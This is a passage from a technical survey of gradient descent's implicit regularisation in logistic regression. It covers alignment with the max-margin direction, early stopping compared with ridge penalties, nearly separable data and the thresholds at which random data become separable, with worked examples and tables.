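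If w starts more than a right angle away, its component along the max-margin direction increases at a rate of at least γL, where L is the training loss. Bao shows that this component becomes positive by time (1/L(0))(e^(‖w(0)‖(V(0)−1)/γ) − 1). From then on, V falls at the rate L/‖w‖ times a factor that measures how strongly the gradient turns w towards the max-margin direction. If this factor stays above some positive κ, V falls at a rate of at least order κγ²/(t ln t), because the loss is at least roughly 1/t and the norm is at most roughly ln(t)/γ². Integrating this rate over time gives a decrease in V of at least order κγ² ln ln t.

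The exact theorem is as follows. There is a threshold δ̄ below 1 that depends on the data. For any fixed Δ above δ̄ and every δ above Δ, V is at most δ after a time of order

exp(exp(−δ/(κγ²))),

where κ is positive and depends on Δ and the data. The threshold is at most 1 − γ. This means that the theorem can guarantee a cosine of about γ, or at best about √γ, which requires the average margin of the examples in the max-margin direction to be close to 1. With γ = 0.1, these cosines correspond to angles of 84 and 72 degrees.

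Bao abbreviates the time to exp(exp(−δ)) and contrasts it with exp(δ^(−1/2)), the time that the long-run rate implies. The short form is easy to misread, because for δ between 0 and 1 it always lies between 1.4 and 2.7. All the information is in the constants that it leaves out. The proof gives an explicit time,

(1/(L(0)γ²)) · exp{(‖w(0)‖γ² + ln 2)(e^(2(V(0)−δ)/(κγ²)) − 1)},

which is doubly exponential in 1/(κγ²). Take γ = 0.5, an average margin of 0.8, a start at a right angle and a target cosine of 0.5. Then κ is about 0.04, the inner exponent is about 100, and the resulting time has more than 10⁴² digits. For the logistic loss the guarantee is weaker still, since the extra factor in the lower bound on the gradient, 0.0014 for 1,000 examples, enters κγ² cubed. The theorem proves that rough alignment happens in finite time, but the guaranteed time is far too long to explain what happens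 in practice.

There is also a lower bound. If L(0) is below e^(‖w(0)‖γ²), then

V(t) ≥ V(0) − C − (2√V(0)/γ²) ln ln(1/L(0) + γ²t),

where C depends on the data and the start. Bao concludes that the doubly exponential time is tight. The two bounds do share the ln ln t form, but their coefficients are far apart. In the example with γ = 0.5 they differ by a factor of about 1,600. Both bounds carry over to gradient descent with a small enough step size, where the number of steps is larger by a factor of 1/η.

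When w starts at zero, its cosine with the max-margin direction is at least γ from the first step, because every gradient step has a component along that direction of at least γ times the step's length, and the same then holds for the sum of the steps. The theorem's contribution is to cover other starting points and to reach a cosine of √γ on favourable data.

In the simulations, alignment is much faster and closer. Bao generated sets of 50 points in the plane with a chosen margin, started from a random vector with a typical size of 0.01, and used a step size of 1/1,024. The table gives the number of steps until the cosine first reached each level.

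| Margin γ | Steps to a cosine of γ | Steps to a cosine of √γ | Steps to a cosine of 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 36 | 39 | 195 |
| 0.2 | 27 | 30 | 165 |
| 0.3 | 22 | 25 | 144 |
| 0.4 | 19 | 22 | 128 |
| 0.5 | 17 | 20 | 115 |

A cosine of 0.999 is an angle of 2.6 degrees. Because the steps are so small, 195 of them amount to an optimisation time of 0.19. The norm is then at most about 0.2, all examples still have nearly equal strength, and w has moved almost straight along the average of the vectors yx. That average must already have been close to the max-margin direction in these data sets, so the simulation shows how quickly the effect of a tiny random start fades under gradient descent. It is weaker evidence that w reaches the max-margin direction when the average points elsewhere.

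On the five points, the average is 29 degrees off, and gradient descent takes an optimisation time of a little over 100 to come within 2.6 degrees. Bao leaves open how to prove alignment better than √γ, and suggests this would probably require further assumptions about the data's structure or a probabilistic argument.

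## Stopping time as a substitute for a norm penalty

A ridge penalty limits a predictor's norm through its strength λ, and early stopping does so through the optimisation time ηt. One inequality connects the two for every convex, smooth training loss, whether or not the data are separable, and suggests the rule λ = 1/(ηt).

### An inequality for every comparator

Let u be any fixed weight vector. It is called a comparator because the inequality compares its loss with the loss that gradient descent has reached. Gradient descent from a zero start satisfies

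L(w_t) + ‖w_t − u‖²/(2ηt) ≤ L(u) + ‖u‖²/(2ηt)

for every u and every number of steps t. The loss must be convex and β-smooth, which means that moving w by some distance changes the gradient by at most β times that distance. The step size must be at most 1/β. For the logistic loss with inputs of norm at most 1, β is at most 1/4, so every step size up to 4 qualifies.

Ji and Telgarsky, Shamir, and Wu and colleagues all use versions of this inequality. Paik, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Basic Inequalities for First-Order Optimization Algorithms with Applications to Statistical Risk Analysis*, extend it to a family of algorithms. Their proof begins with the squared distance to u after one step:

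‖w_{j+1} − u‖² = ‖w_j − u‖² − 2η∇L(w_j)·(w_j − u) + η²‖∇L(w_j)‖².

A convex function lies above its tangents, so ∇L(w_j)·(w_j − u) is at least L(w_j) − L(u). Smoothness ensures that a step of size at most 1/β lowers the loss by at least (η/2)‖∇L(w_j)‖², so the last term is at most 2η(L(w_j) − L(w_{j+1})). When we put both bounds in, L(w_j) cancels:

‖w_{j+1} − u‖² ≤ ‖w_j − u‖² + 2η(L(u) − L(w_{j+1})).

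Now add up this line over the first t steps. All the intermediate distances cancel, leaving only the first, ‖u‖², and the last. The loss never rises, so each L(w_{j+1}) is at least L(w_t), and

‖w_t − u‖² ≤ ‖u‖² + 2ηt(L(u) − L(w_t)).

Dividing by 2ηt gives the inequality.

If u minimises the loss, dropping the distance term gives the textbook result that the loss of w_t exceeds the minimum by at most ‖u‖²/(2ηt). Paik and colleagues stress the value of keeping that term and letting u be any vector. For instance, Shamir's bound of 2‖u‖ on the norm of w_t then covers gradient descent too, as long as the loss of w_t is no lower than that of u. When the classes overlap, u can be the minimiser, so the bound holds for the whole run. The overlapping five-point set in the first section has a minimiser of norm 1.60, so the norm of w_t never exceeds 3.2 on that set.

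### The penalty that matches a stopping time

Let u_λ be the ridge solution, which minimises L(w) + (λ/2)‖w‖². By definition,

L(u_λ) + (λ/2)‖u_λ‖² ≤ L(u) + (λ/2)‖u‖²

for every u. The right-hand side is the same as in the comparator inequality if λ = 1/(ηt). The left-hand sides still differ, because one contains the norm of the solution and the other its distance from u.

Convexity gives a sharper version for ridge. The gradient of L at u_λ is −λu_λ, since the penalty and the loss must balance there. The tangent at u_λ therefore gives L(u) ≥ L(u_λ) − λu_λ·(u − u_λ), which rearranges to

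L(u_λ) + (λ/2)‖u_λ − u‖² + (λ/2)‖u_λ‖² ≤ L(u) + (λ/2)‖u‖².

With λ = 1/(ηt), the ridge solution satisfies the comparator inequality with an extra term of slack. Any bound that follows from this inequality alone therefore applies to both the ridge solution and the early-stopped predictor, including the generalisation guarantees in a later section.

The simplest comparator is u = 0, whose logistic loss is ln 2. Since L(w_t) is positive, the inequality gives

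‖w_t‖ ≤ √(2 ln 2 · ηt), or about 1.18√(ηt).

The bound on the norm, which is proportional to √(ηt), holds for any data, whatever the margin or labels. It is very loose when the margin is large. With the single example x = 1, the norm at ηt = 1,000 is 6.9, while the bound is 37. With x = 0.1, the norm at the same time is 21.8. More generally, for any ηt, a single example with a margin of about 2.9/√(ηt) produces a norm of about 0.69√(ηt), so a bound that doesn't depend on the margin can improve on the square root by at most a constant factor.

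On separable data, a comparator in the max-margin direction brings back the logarithm. If γ²ηt is at least 1 and u has length ln(γ²ηt)/γ, then L(u) is at most 1/(γ²ηt), and the inequality gives

‖w_t‖ ≤ (2 ln(γ²ηt) + √2)/γ.

This is about twice the long-run rate, as in Shamir's bound, but it applies directly to gradient descent with any step size up to 1/β.

### How far apart the two predictors can be

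Wu and colleagues use the ridge solution itself as the comparator. They prove that, with λ = 1/(ηt),

‖w_t − u_λ‖ ≤ ‖w_t‖/√2

at every stopping time, for every convex, smooth loss. After multiplication by ηt, the comparator inequality with u = u_λ reads

½‖w_t − u_λ‖² − ½‖u_λ‖² ≤ ηt(L(u_λ) − L(w_t)).

By convexity, L(u_λ) − L(w_t) is at most ∇L(u_λ)·(u_λ − w_t). The gradient there is −u_λ/(ηt), so the right-hand side is at most u_λ·w_t − ‖u_λ‖². Moving ½‖u_λ‖² across gives

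½‖w_t − u_λ‖² ≤ u_λ·w_t − ½‖u_λ‖² = ½‖w_t‖² − ½‖w_t − u_λ‖²,

and collecting the distances on the left gives the theorem.

u_λ lies in a ball around w_t whose radius is 0.71 times the norm of w_t. The angle between the two vectors is therefore at most 45 degrees, and ‖w_t‖ is between 0.585 and 3.415 times ‖u_λ‖.

These guarantees are loose, because two predictors 45 degrees apart disagree on a quarter of inputs spread evenly over all directions. The match is much closer on the separable five-point set with the odd example (0.5, −1.5). After 100 steps with η = 1, gradient descent reaches (5.35, 0.25), and the ridge solution with λ = 0.01 is (3.81, 0.25). The angle between them is about 1 degree, and their norms differ by a factor of 1.4.

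With the single example x = 1, we can compare ridge and gradient flow over long times. The ridge solution satisfies w(1 + e^w) = 1/λ, and gradient flow satisfies w + e^w = ηt + 1. The last column of the table gives the λ that exactly reproduces the early-stopped norm, as a multiple of 1/(ηt).

| Time ηt | Norm with early stopping | Ridge norm with λ = 1/(ηt) | Ratio | λ that matches, times ηt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
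| 10 | 2.18 | 1.63 | 1.33 | 0.47 |
| 1,000 | 6.90 | 5.25 | 1.32 | 0.15 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.82 | 11.38 | 1.21 | 0.072 |

With λ = 1/(ηt), the ridge solution has a smaller norm than the early-stopped iterate w_t throughout training. Early on, the gradient hardly changes, so w_t is nearly ηt times the initial negative gradient, and the ridge solution is nearly the same negative gradient divided by λ. The rule is then almost exact. Later, the gradient shrinks. The iterate w_t still includes the large early gradients, while the ridge solution depends only on the gradient at that solution. At large times the early-stopped norm is about ln(ηt) and the ridge norm is about ln(ηt) − ln ln(ηt), so their ratio tends to 1 but their difference slowly grows without limit. The rule λ = 1/(ηt) therefore gives the right order of magnitude for moderate training times, but matching the norm after long training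 takes a weaker penalty, about 1/(ηt ln(ηt)).

### A bound on the penalised loss

Paik and colleagues compare the two methods by the quantity that ridge minimises. In the comparator inequality, ‖u‖² − ‖w_t − u‖² equals 2u·w_t − ‖w_t‖². This is at most 2‖u‖‖w_t‖ − ‖w_t‖², and hence at most 2‖u‖² − ½‖w_t‖². Substituting this gives

L(w_t) + ‖w_t‖²/(4ηt) ≤ L(u) + ‖u‖²/(ηt)

for every u. The left-hand side is the ridge objective of w_t with strength 1/(2ηt). It can't be lower than the minimum of that objective, and by the inequality it is at most the minimum of the objective with strength 2/(ηt). Paik and colleagues call these two limits a training envelope. Their penalty lacks the factor of one half, so in their notation the two strengths are 1/(4ηt) and 1/(ηt).

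With the single example x = 1 at time 10, the early-stopped predictor has a penalized loss of 0.2259, between the lower limit of 0.2257 and the upper limit of 0.407. The predictor is therefore almost optimal for the weaker penalty. This fits the table above, where the matching λ at time 10 is 0.47/(ηt).

Paik and colleagues see the same pattern in simulated logistic regression. They drew inputs with independent standard normal entries and labels from the logistic model. One data set had 200 examples and 20 features, with a true weight vector of norm about 0.8. The other had 100 examples and 200 features, which made it separable, and a true norm of about 4. The penalised loss of gradient descent stayed close to the lower limit along the path.

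Paik and colleagues also measured the prediction risk, here the expected logistic loss on fresh labels for the same inputs. The risk curves of gradient descent and ridge were closest overall with λ = 1/(2ηt). Their lowest points were nearly equal, and neither method was consistently better. The individual weights also followed similar paths, although none of the paper's theorems covers this. They chose the signal strength so that the risk first falls and then rises during training, which tests the match in cases where the amount of regularisation matters. The simulations cover only well-specified models with independent features.

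### Least squares, where the match has an exact formula

The idea is older than its use in classification. Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018), in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, trace it to 1974 work on inverse problems in applied mathematics and 1989 work on neural networks. They credit Friedman and Popescu (2004) with one of the first explicit links between gradient descent and a squared-norm penalty.

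Least squares allows a much more precise comparison of early stopping with a norm penalty because the curvature of its loss doesn't depend on w. The space of weights splits into perpendicular directions, each with a fixed curvature s, and training proceeds independently in each. Starting from zero, gradient flow covers a fraction 1 − e^(−sηt) of the distance to the least-squares fit in each direction by time ηt, while ridge regression with penalty λ covers a fraction s/(s + λ). Both fit high-curvature directions first and shrink the others more.

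| Curvature times ηt | Fraction fitted by early stopping | Fraction fitted by ridge, λ = 1/(ηt) | λ that matches, times ηt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.5% | 9.1% | 0.95 |
| 1 | 63.2% | 50.0% | 0.58 |
| 3 | 95.0% | 75.0% | 0.16 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 90.9% | 0.0005 |

No single λ makes the two fractions agree in every direction, so an exact match needs a separate penalty for each direction, of strength s/(e^(sηt) − 1). Ali and colleagues prove that early-stopped gradient flow is the unique solution of least squares with this penalty, and they give a similar formula for gradient descent with finite steps. The penalty is close to 1/(ηt) in directions that training has barely fitted and almost zero in those it has finished fitting. *On the connections between algorithmic regularization and penalization for convex losses* (2019) generalises this kind of exact match by giving a geometric condition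 on the optimisation path of a convex function. When the condition holds, the iterates coincide with the solutions of a penalised problem.

Averaging early-stopped solutions can also match a ridge solution exactly. If we stop gradient flow at a random time drawn from an exponential distribution with mean 1/λ, the average fraction fitted in a direction of curvature s is s/(s + λ), the same fraction that ridge regression fits with penalty λ. Neu and Rosasco (2018) found a weighting of gradient descent's iterates whose average is also a ridge solution.

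Ali and colleagues prove that, at every stopping time t, the estimation risk of gradient flow (the expected squared distance from the true weights) is at most 1.69 times that of ridge regression with λ = 1/(ηt). The theorem assumes that the labels are a linear function of the inputs plus uncorrelated noise of constant variance, but it makes no assumption about the inputs.

The constant follows from the two fractions. Write z for sηt. The risk in each direction is the sum of two parts:

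- The squared bias is proportional to the square of the fraction still unfitted. This fraction is e^(−z) for gradient flow and 1/(1 + z) for ridge, and e^(−z) is never larger.
- The variance is proportional to the square of the fraction fitted. This fraction is 1 − e^(−z) for gradient flow and z/(1 + z) for ridge. The ratio of the first to the second peaks at about 1.2985, near z = 1.8.

The variance of gradient flow is therefore at most 1.2985², or 1.69, times that of ridge with λ = 1/(ηt), and its squared bias is no larger. Early stopping fits more of both the signal and the noise than ridge does.

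The factor also holds for predictions at the training inputs. For new inputs, the proof requires averaging the risk over true weight vectors drawn from a distribution with no preferred direction. If each method uses its best setting, the ratio of early stopping's average risk to ridge's lies between 1 and 1.22. It cannot fall below 1 because ridge with the best λ is the optimal estimator when the true weights and the noise are normally distributed.

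None of this transfers directly to logistic regression. The curvature of the logistic loss shrinks as the examples gain margin, so there are no fixed directions and no closed formula for w_t. Wu and colleagues give this as a reason the sharp least-squares analyses don't carry over. Their 45-degree theorem concerns the distance between the predictors and doesn't imply a factor comparable to 1.69.

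In *Connecting Optimization and Regularization Paths*, Suggala, Prasad and Ravikumar (2018) partly extend the comparison to general losses. They assume a smooth loss that is strongly convex, meaning that its curvature stays above a positive constant in every direction. For gradient flow, they give an explicit upper bound on the distance between the optimization path and the regularization path. The bound is zero when the curvature is the same everywhere, so the paths coincide.

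Without strong convexity, gradient flow and the penalised solutions may end at different points, even if the loss is convex and smooth. Suggala and colleagues give the example f(x, y) = (x + 1)²/(y + 100), with gradient flow starting at (2, 1). Every point with x = −1 is a minimiser. With a penalty on the distance from the start, the penalised solutions tend to the nearest minimiser, (−1, 1), as the penalty shrinks to zero. Along the flow, (y + 100)² + (x + 1)²/2 stays constant, so the flow ends at about (−1, 1.022).

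### Long training on separable data

On separable data, the ridge solution's norm grows without limit as λ goes to zero, and its direction approaches the max-margin direction. Suggala and colleagues show, for the exponential loss, that the norm grows like ln(1/λ) and that its margin's shortfall from the maximum shrinks roughly like 1/ln(1/λ). Gradient descent has the same rates, with optimisation time in place of 1/λ.

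The weight vectors from gradient descent and from the norm penalty can move further apart even when their directions have the same limit. Wu and colleagues prove that the distance between them tends to zero if the support vectors span the same space as the whole training set and λ is a suitable function of t. They split each vector into a component along the max-margin direction and a component orthogonal to it, and choose λ so that the first components are equal. The orthogonal components tend to the same finite point, where the support vectors' contributions to the orthogonal part of the gradient cancel. The penalty also contributes to this part, but its contribution shrinks relative to the loss gradient as the norm grows.

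On the separable five-point set, the balance point is ln(2)/3, or about 0.231. If λ is chosen so that the first components of gradient descent and ridge agree, their second components differ by about 0.012 after 100 steps, 0.005 after 1,000 and 0.002 after 1,000,000. This λ is 0.0034 after 100 steps and 0.0002 after 1,000, well below 1/(ηt). With λ = 1/(ηt), the distance between gradient descent and ridge would grow slowly, as in the one-example table.

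The distance can diverge for every choice of λ if the support-vector condition fails. The counterexample of Wu and colleagues has two inputs with label +1, (γ, 0) and (γ, γ₂), where γ₂ is smaller than γ. The first input alone determines the max-margin direction, (1, 0). The pair (1, 0) and (1, 1) from the previous section has the same structure with simpler numbers.

Under the exponential loss, gradient flow on this pair satisfies w₂ + e^(w₂) = w₁ + 1, as before. To find the ridge solutions, we can replace L with ln L, which changes only the penalty strength that belongs to each solution. Here

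ln L = −w₁ + ln(1 + e^(−w₂)) − ln 2,

so the two weights separate. Ridge with strength μ gives w₁ = 1/μ and w₂(1 + e^(w₂)) = 1/μ, and hence w₂(1 + e^(w₂)) = w₁. When the first weights of the two paths are equal, the second weights are therefore the two norms in the one-example table, with w₁ in place of ηt. When w₁ is 10, they are 2.18 and 1.63. When w₁ is 1,000, they are 6.90 and 5.25. The gap grows roughly like ln ln w₁. No other λ brings the paths much closer, because the ridge path is almost parallel to the first axis at that stage.

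The two predictors diverge extremely slowly over training, because w₁ grows only like the logarithm of ηt. The gap between them is about 0.63 on a norm of about 13 at ηt = 1,000,000, and about 0.86 at ηt = 10¹². w₁ would reach 1,000 only after a time with more than 400 digits. In any feasible run, then, the two predictors on this data set remain close relative to their norms. Wu and colleagues conjecture that on every separable data set the distance tends either to zero or to infinity.

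### Losses with heavier tails

The agreement in direction also holds for many other losses. In *Gradient descent follows the regularization path for general losses*, Ji, Dudík and colleagues (2020) consider any convex loss that decreases strictly to zero as m grows. Their regularisation path consists of the vectors w̄(B), where w̄(B) has the lowest training loss among all vectors of norm at most B. They prove that, on separable data and with a small enough constant step size, if either gradient descent or the regularisation path converges to a direction, the other converges to the same one.

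One half of the proof reuses the one-step inequality from the start of this section. Until gradient descent leaves the ball of radius B, its loss is at least that of w̄(B), so its distance from w̄(B) never increases. Suppose that gradient descent converges to one direction while w̄(B), for some very large B, points in another. Gradient descent would pass near the point of its ray closest to w̄(B) and continue outwards, moving away from w̄(B) while still inside the ball, which contradicts the inequality.

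The shared direction depends on how quickly the loss falls. Rosset, Zhu and Hastie studied this for penalised solutions in 2004. Their condition, as Suggala and colleagues restate it, is that for every positive ε, the ratio of the loss at (1 − ε)m to the loss at m grows without limit as m grows. When this holds, the ridge direction tends to the max-margin direction on separable data. The exponential loss meets the condition, since its ratio is e^(εm), but the loss 1/m does not, since its ratio is the constant 1/(1 − ε).

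With the loss 1/m, an example with margin m has coefficient 1/m² in the gradient, instead of roughly e^(−m) with the logistic loss. If one example has three times the margin of another, its coefficient is always a ninth as large, however long the weight vector grows. Examples far from the boundary therefore keep influencing the vector's direction, and a large group of them can outweigh a single example near the boundary.

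Ji and colleagues construct such a case with n − 1 copies of the input (0.1, 0.1) and one input (0.6, −0.8), all labelled +1. The largest margin is about 0.136 for every n, since repeating an example doesn't change the margin. With a loss of m^(−b) for m above 1, both paths converge to a direction whose margin shrinks like n^(−1/(b+1)). For the loss 1/m, this margin is about 0.028 with 1,000 copies and 0.003 with 100,000. Up to constants, this is the fastest the margin can shrink for losses of this kind when the largest margin stays fixed.

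They also construct a convex loss for which neither path has a limiting direction. The loss switches infinitely often between e^(−m) and 1/m, with the switches so far apart that the direction swings back and forth forever. This can't happen with the logistic loss, because its tail is exponential.

These results concern the limit of long training. Ji and colleagues remark that the results justify only fairly late stopping, and they leave open what happens for general losses when training stops much earlier. The theorem of Wu and colleagues covers those early times for every convex, smooth loss, but it guarantees only that the angle between the gradient descent solution and the norm-penalized solution is at most 45 degrees.

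## Data that are only nearly separable

A data set is nearly separable if removing a small part of it makes it separable. In some of these data sets, a weight vector exists that classifies part of the examples correctly and leaves all the others exactly on the boundary. Gradient descent can move along that vector forever, so the norm still grows without limit. In others, every weight vector misclassifies at least one example. The loss then has a finite minimiser, possibly one with a very large norm, and the weights stop growing once gradient descent reaches it.

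### Growth along a ray

Suppose the input (0, 1) appears four times, three times with the label +1 and once with −1, and the input (1, 0) appears once with the label +1. No predictor gets all four copies of (0, 1) right, but removing the copy labeled −1 makes the set separable.

Ji and Telgarsky split any data set into a separable part and a remainder. An example belongs to the separable part if some weight vector gives it a positive margin and gives no other example a negative margin. The example with input (1, 0) belongs to it, because the vector (1, 0) gives that example a positive margin and gives the other four a score of zero. The copies of (0, 1) do not, because they appear with both labels, and a vector that gives one label a positive margin gives the opposite label a negative one. The sum of the vectors found for the examples in the separable part classifies that part correctly and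 gives every remaining example a score of zero.

The remaining examples span a subspace S, which is the vertical axis here. Any vector in S that is right on one of these examples is wrong on another, so their loss eventually rises in every direction within S and has a unique minimiser v̄ there. Three copies each push w₂ up with strength 1/(1 + e^(w₂)), and one pushes it down with strength e^(w₂)/(1 + e^(w₂)). These balance when e^(w₂) = 3, so v̄ = (0, ln 3). Among the directions orthogonal to S, the separable part has a max-margin direction ū, here (1, 0) with margin γ = 1. Gradient descent approaches the ray v̄ + rū, and r grows like ln(t)/γ.

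The two weights don't interact on these data, so gradient flow has an exact solution. The first weight satisfies w₁ + e^(w₁) = ηt/5 + 1, which is the one-example formula with t replaced by t/5.

| Time ηt | w₁ | w₂ | Angle to ū |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 48.4° |
| 100 | 2.90 | 1.10 | 20.8° |
| 1,000 | 5.28 | 1.10 | 11.8° |
| 1,000,000 | 12.21 | 1.10 | 5.1° |

The training loss approaches 0.450 instead of zero, and exceeds that limit by about 1/(ηt). The offset v̄ never disappears, so the angle to ū shrinks only as fast as ‖v̄‖/r.

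Ji and Telgarsky prove rates for a zero start and inputs of norm at most 1. With a constant step size of at most 1, the loss after t steps exceeds its infimum by at most

e^(‖v̄‖)/t + (‖v̄‖² + ln²(t)/γ²)/(2ηt).

The proof uses the comparator v̄ + ū ln(t)/γ. It is optimal for the remaining examples and gives every separable example an m of at least ln t − ‖v̄‖, which explains the first term. In the example with η = 1, the bound is 0.027 after 1,000 steps, while the true gap is about 0.001.

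Their rates for the weights assume a step size of 1/√(j + 1) at step j. The squared distance from v̄ to the part of w in S is at most of order ln²(t)/√t, and the part orthogonal to S grows like ln t. The squared distance between the direction of w and ū is at most of order ln ln t/ln t. The same bounds hold for the lowest-loss vector whose norm is at most that of w, so the match between stopping and a norm limit extends to these data. Ji and colleagues extend their result on shared limiting directions to such data, and prove that gradient descent and the regularisation path both converge to v̄ within S.

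This structure requires some examples to lie exactly on the boundary of a vector that otherwise separates the data. Candès and Sur note that this has probability zero when the inputs are normally distributed. It is more likely with features that are zero for most examples, such as an indicator for a rare word that occurs only in documents of one class.

Small changes to the inputs remove the ray. Changing yx for the contradictory example from (0, −1) to (−0.01, −1) leaves no separable part, and the loss has a minimiser at about (4.88, 1.09). Changing it to (0.01, −1) makes the whole set separable with a margin of about 0.005. At ηt = 100, w₁ is within 0.1 of the value in the table after either change. At ηt = 1,000,000, w₁ is 4.88 with the first change and several hundred with the second, compared with 12.21 for the original data.

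### A finite minimiser far from the origin

A single input x = 1 shows what happens when the minimiser is finite. Suppose that the label is wrong in a fraction q of its copies, with q below one half. The correct copies push w up with total strength (1 − q)/(1 + e^w), and the wrong ones push it down with total strength qe^w/(1 + e^w). The difference simplifies to

w′ = 1/(1 + e^w) − q.

This is the equation for clean labels with the constant q subtracted. The weight stops growing when the two terms are equal, at w = ln((1 − q)/q), which is 6.91 for q = 0.001.

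| Time ηt | w with q = 0 | w with q = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 2.17 |
| 100 | 4.57 | 4.52 |
| 1,000 | 6.90 | 6.44 |
| 10,000 | 9.21 | 6.91 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.82 | 6.91 |

Once w is fairly large and q is small, the exact solution is close to

w ≈ ln((1 − e^(−qηt))/q).

When qηt is small, w is about ln(ηt), and the noisy run falls short of the clean one by only about qηt/2. When qηt is large, w is about ln(1/q). The change happens around ηt = 1/q, where w is about 0.46 below both the clean run and its own limit, whatever the value of q. Until then, the number of steps sets the norm almost as it does on separable data. Once ηt is a few multiples of 1/q larger, extra steps have practically no effect, so stopping at ηt = 10,000 or at 1,000,000 returns practically the same predictor.

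If the input is x = γ, the limit becomes ln((1 − q)/q)/γ and the horizon becomes 1/(qγ²), because m changes γ² times as fast. A ridge penalty has a similar horizon, beyond which reducing λ barely changes the norm. For x = 1 and q = 0.001, the ridge norm is 5.1 with λ = 0.001, 6.4 with λ = 0.0001 and 6.9 without a penalty.

Different directions in the same data set can have different horizons. In the ray example, w₂ follows this equation with q = 1/4 and settles well before ηt = 100, while w₁ has no horizon. In the altered set with (−0.01, −1), the contradictory example pulls w₁ back with an effective q of about 0.0076, and the time scale is five times longer, so the horizon is about ηt = 660. Early stopping at ηt = 300 would limit w₁ but not w₂.

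These calculations assume small steps. *Gradient Descent on Logistic Regression with Non-Separable Data and Large Step Sizes* (2024) studies step sizes above the usual stability limit, where gradient descent is no longer guaranteed to reach the minimiser.

### Measuring the distance from separability

For data with many features, a single number can play the role of q. In *Condition Number Analysis of Logistic Regression*, Freund, Grigas and Mazumder (2018) define the degree of non-separability D as the smallest value, over all directions u, of the average of max(0, −m) over the training set. Only misclassified examples contribute to this average, weighted by how wrong they are. They prove that D equals the size, in a suitable norm, of the smallest change to the inputs that makes the data separable. D is zero for separable data and for data with a ray.

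The logistic loss is always at least max(0, −m), so L(w) ≥ D‖w‖ for every w. Hence

‖w‖ ≤ L(w)/D.

The bound applies to every gradient descent iterate as well as to the minimiser. In the one-input example, D = q. With q = 0.001, the minimum loss is 0.0079, so the bound on the minimiser's norm is 7.9, close to the true value of 6.9. For the overlapping five-point set from the first section, D is about 0.063 and the minimum loss is 0.361, which gives a bound of 5.7, compared with a true norm of 1.60.

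Freund and colleagues also use D to bound the excess training loss after t steps of gradient descent. The bound is proportional to 1/(tD²), so it weakens quickly as the data approach separability. In the one-input example with q = 0.001 and their step size of 4, the bound is about 0.96/(tq²), which drops below the starting loss of 0.69 only after 1.4 million steps. Gradient descent brings w within 0.05 of its limit in about 750 steps, so the bound greatly overstates how long convergence takes here.

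### When random data are separable

Whether a data set has a finite minimiser depends largely on the number of features d relative to the number of examples n. Cover counted the labellings that a linear predictor can produce. If n inputs in d dimensions are in general position (any d of them are linearly independent), the number is

2 · [C(n − 1, 0) + C(n − 1, 1) + … + C(n − 1, d − 1)],

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. There are 2ⁿ labellings in total. Dividing by this number gives the probability that fair coin-flip labels are separable, which is also the probability that n − 1 coin tosses give at most d − 1 heads. The expected number of heads is about n/2, which is why the threshold lies at d = n/2. With 100 examples, the probability is about 2% for 40 features, 50% for 50 and 98% for 60. With 10,000 examples, it rises from 2% to 98% between 4,900 and 5,100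 features.

In *The Likelihood Ratio Test in High-Dimensional Logistic Regression*, Sur, Chen and Candès (2017) explain the same threshold geometrically for normally distributed inputs. The vectors of m values that linear predictors can produce on the training set form a random d-dimensional subspace of an n-dimensional space. The data are separable if this subspace contains a vector with only positive entries. The set of all vectors with only positive entries behaves like a subspace of dimension n/2, so the two almost certainly meet when d + n/2 exceeds n. They also prove that, below the threshold, the norm of the minimiser stays bounded as n and d grow in a fixed ratio.

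When labels depend on the inputs, separation is easier and the threshold drops. Candès and Sur give an exact formula for labels that follow the logistic model. Let s be the standard deviation of the true score, and consider a model without a constant term. In large samples, a finite minimiser exists if d/n is below

h(s) = min over c of E[(cV − Z)₊²],

and does not exist if d/n is above it. Here V is the label times a standard normal variable X, the label is +1 with probability 1/(1 + e^(−sX)), Z is an independent standard normal variable, and the subscript + replaces negative values by zero. With s = 0 the formula gives Cover's 1/2. With s = √5 it gives about 0.33, and it tends to 0 as s grows. The transition takes place over a range of d/n of order 1/√n.

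Candès and Sur checked their theory in simulations with n = 4,000. For labels that are unrelated to the inputs and 90% of which are +1, the exact threshold is d/n = 0.255. In the simulations, a finite minimiser existed in every data set with d/n below 0.24 (960 features) and in none with d/n above 0.28 (1,120 features). *The existence of maximum likelihood estimate* (2019) extends the result to elliptical input distributions and to other models of a two-valued label.

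Chardon and colleagues show that when the signal strength B is large, a finite minimiser requires on the order of Bd examples. If the number of examples n is much smaller than Bd but much larger than B, the true weight vector usually misclassifies some examples, but another vector separates the data because there are enough features to fit those examples too.

Even when the minimiser is finite, it can be much longer than the true weight vector. Sur and Candès (2018), in *A Modern Maximum-Likelihood Theory for High-dimensional Logistic Regression*, simulated 4,000 examples with s = √5 and 800 features, so d/n was 0.2, well below the separability threshold of 0.33. The fitted weights scattered around 1.5 times the true ones, which made the predicted probabilities too close to 0 and 1. On such data the norm has a finite limit, but stopping earlier still gives a shorter vector.

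### Gradient descent near the threshold

Beck, Levi and Bar Sinai's *Grokking at the Edge of Linear Separability* (2024) studies training close to d/n = 1/2. The inputs are normally distributed around the origin with standard deviation σ, all have the same label, and the predictor has a constant term b. This setup models two classes with a gap along one axis and noise along all others. The constant term alone can classify every input correctly, so the data are always separable. Whether w keeps growing depends on whether the inputs would also be separable without b.

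When d/n is below 1/2, the training inputs are almost certainly not linearly separable from the origin. The weight vector w then converges to a finite limit while the bias b keeps growing in magnitude, and accuracy on new inputs tends to 100%. When d/n is above 1/2, the norm of w and the magnitude of b both grow like ln t, so the accuracy stays below 100%. Beck and colleagues prove that the limiting norm of w diverges as d/n approaches 1/2 from below.

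They solve a simplified model with two points exactly. Its parameter δ = 1 − 2d/n measures the distance below the threshold. For the exponential loss without a constant term and with σ = 1, gradient flow follows

w′ = ½(e^(−w) − δe^(δw)).

For small δ, this equation is nearly the label-noise equation with q = δ. The limit is ln(1/δ)/(1 + δ), which is 2.1 at d/n = 0.45 and 6.9 at d/n = 0.4995. The horizon is again of order 1/δ, so a data set very close to the threshold behaves like a separable one for most practical training times.

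The constant term slows w down without changing its path. It multiplies the strength of every example by the same factor, which falls roughly like 1/t, so by time t, w has moved only as far as it would have moved in a time of order ln t without that factor. Exactly at the threshold, the norm of w therefore grows like ln ln t.

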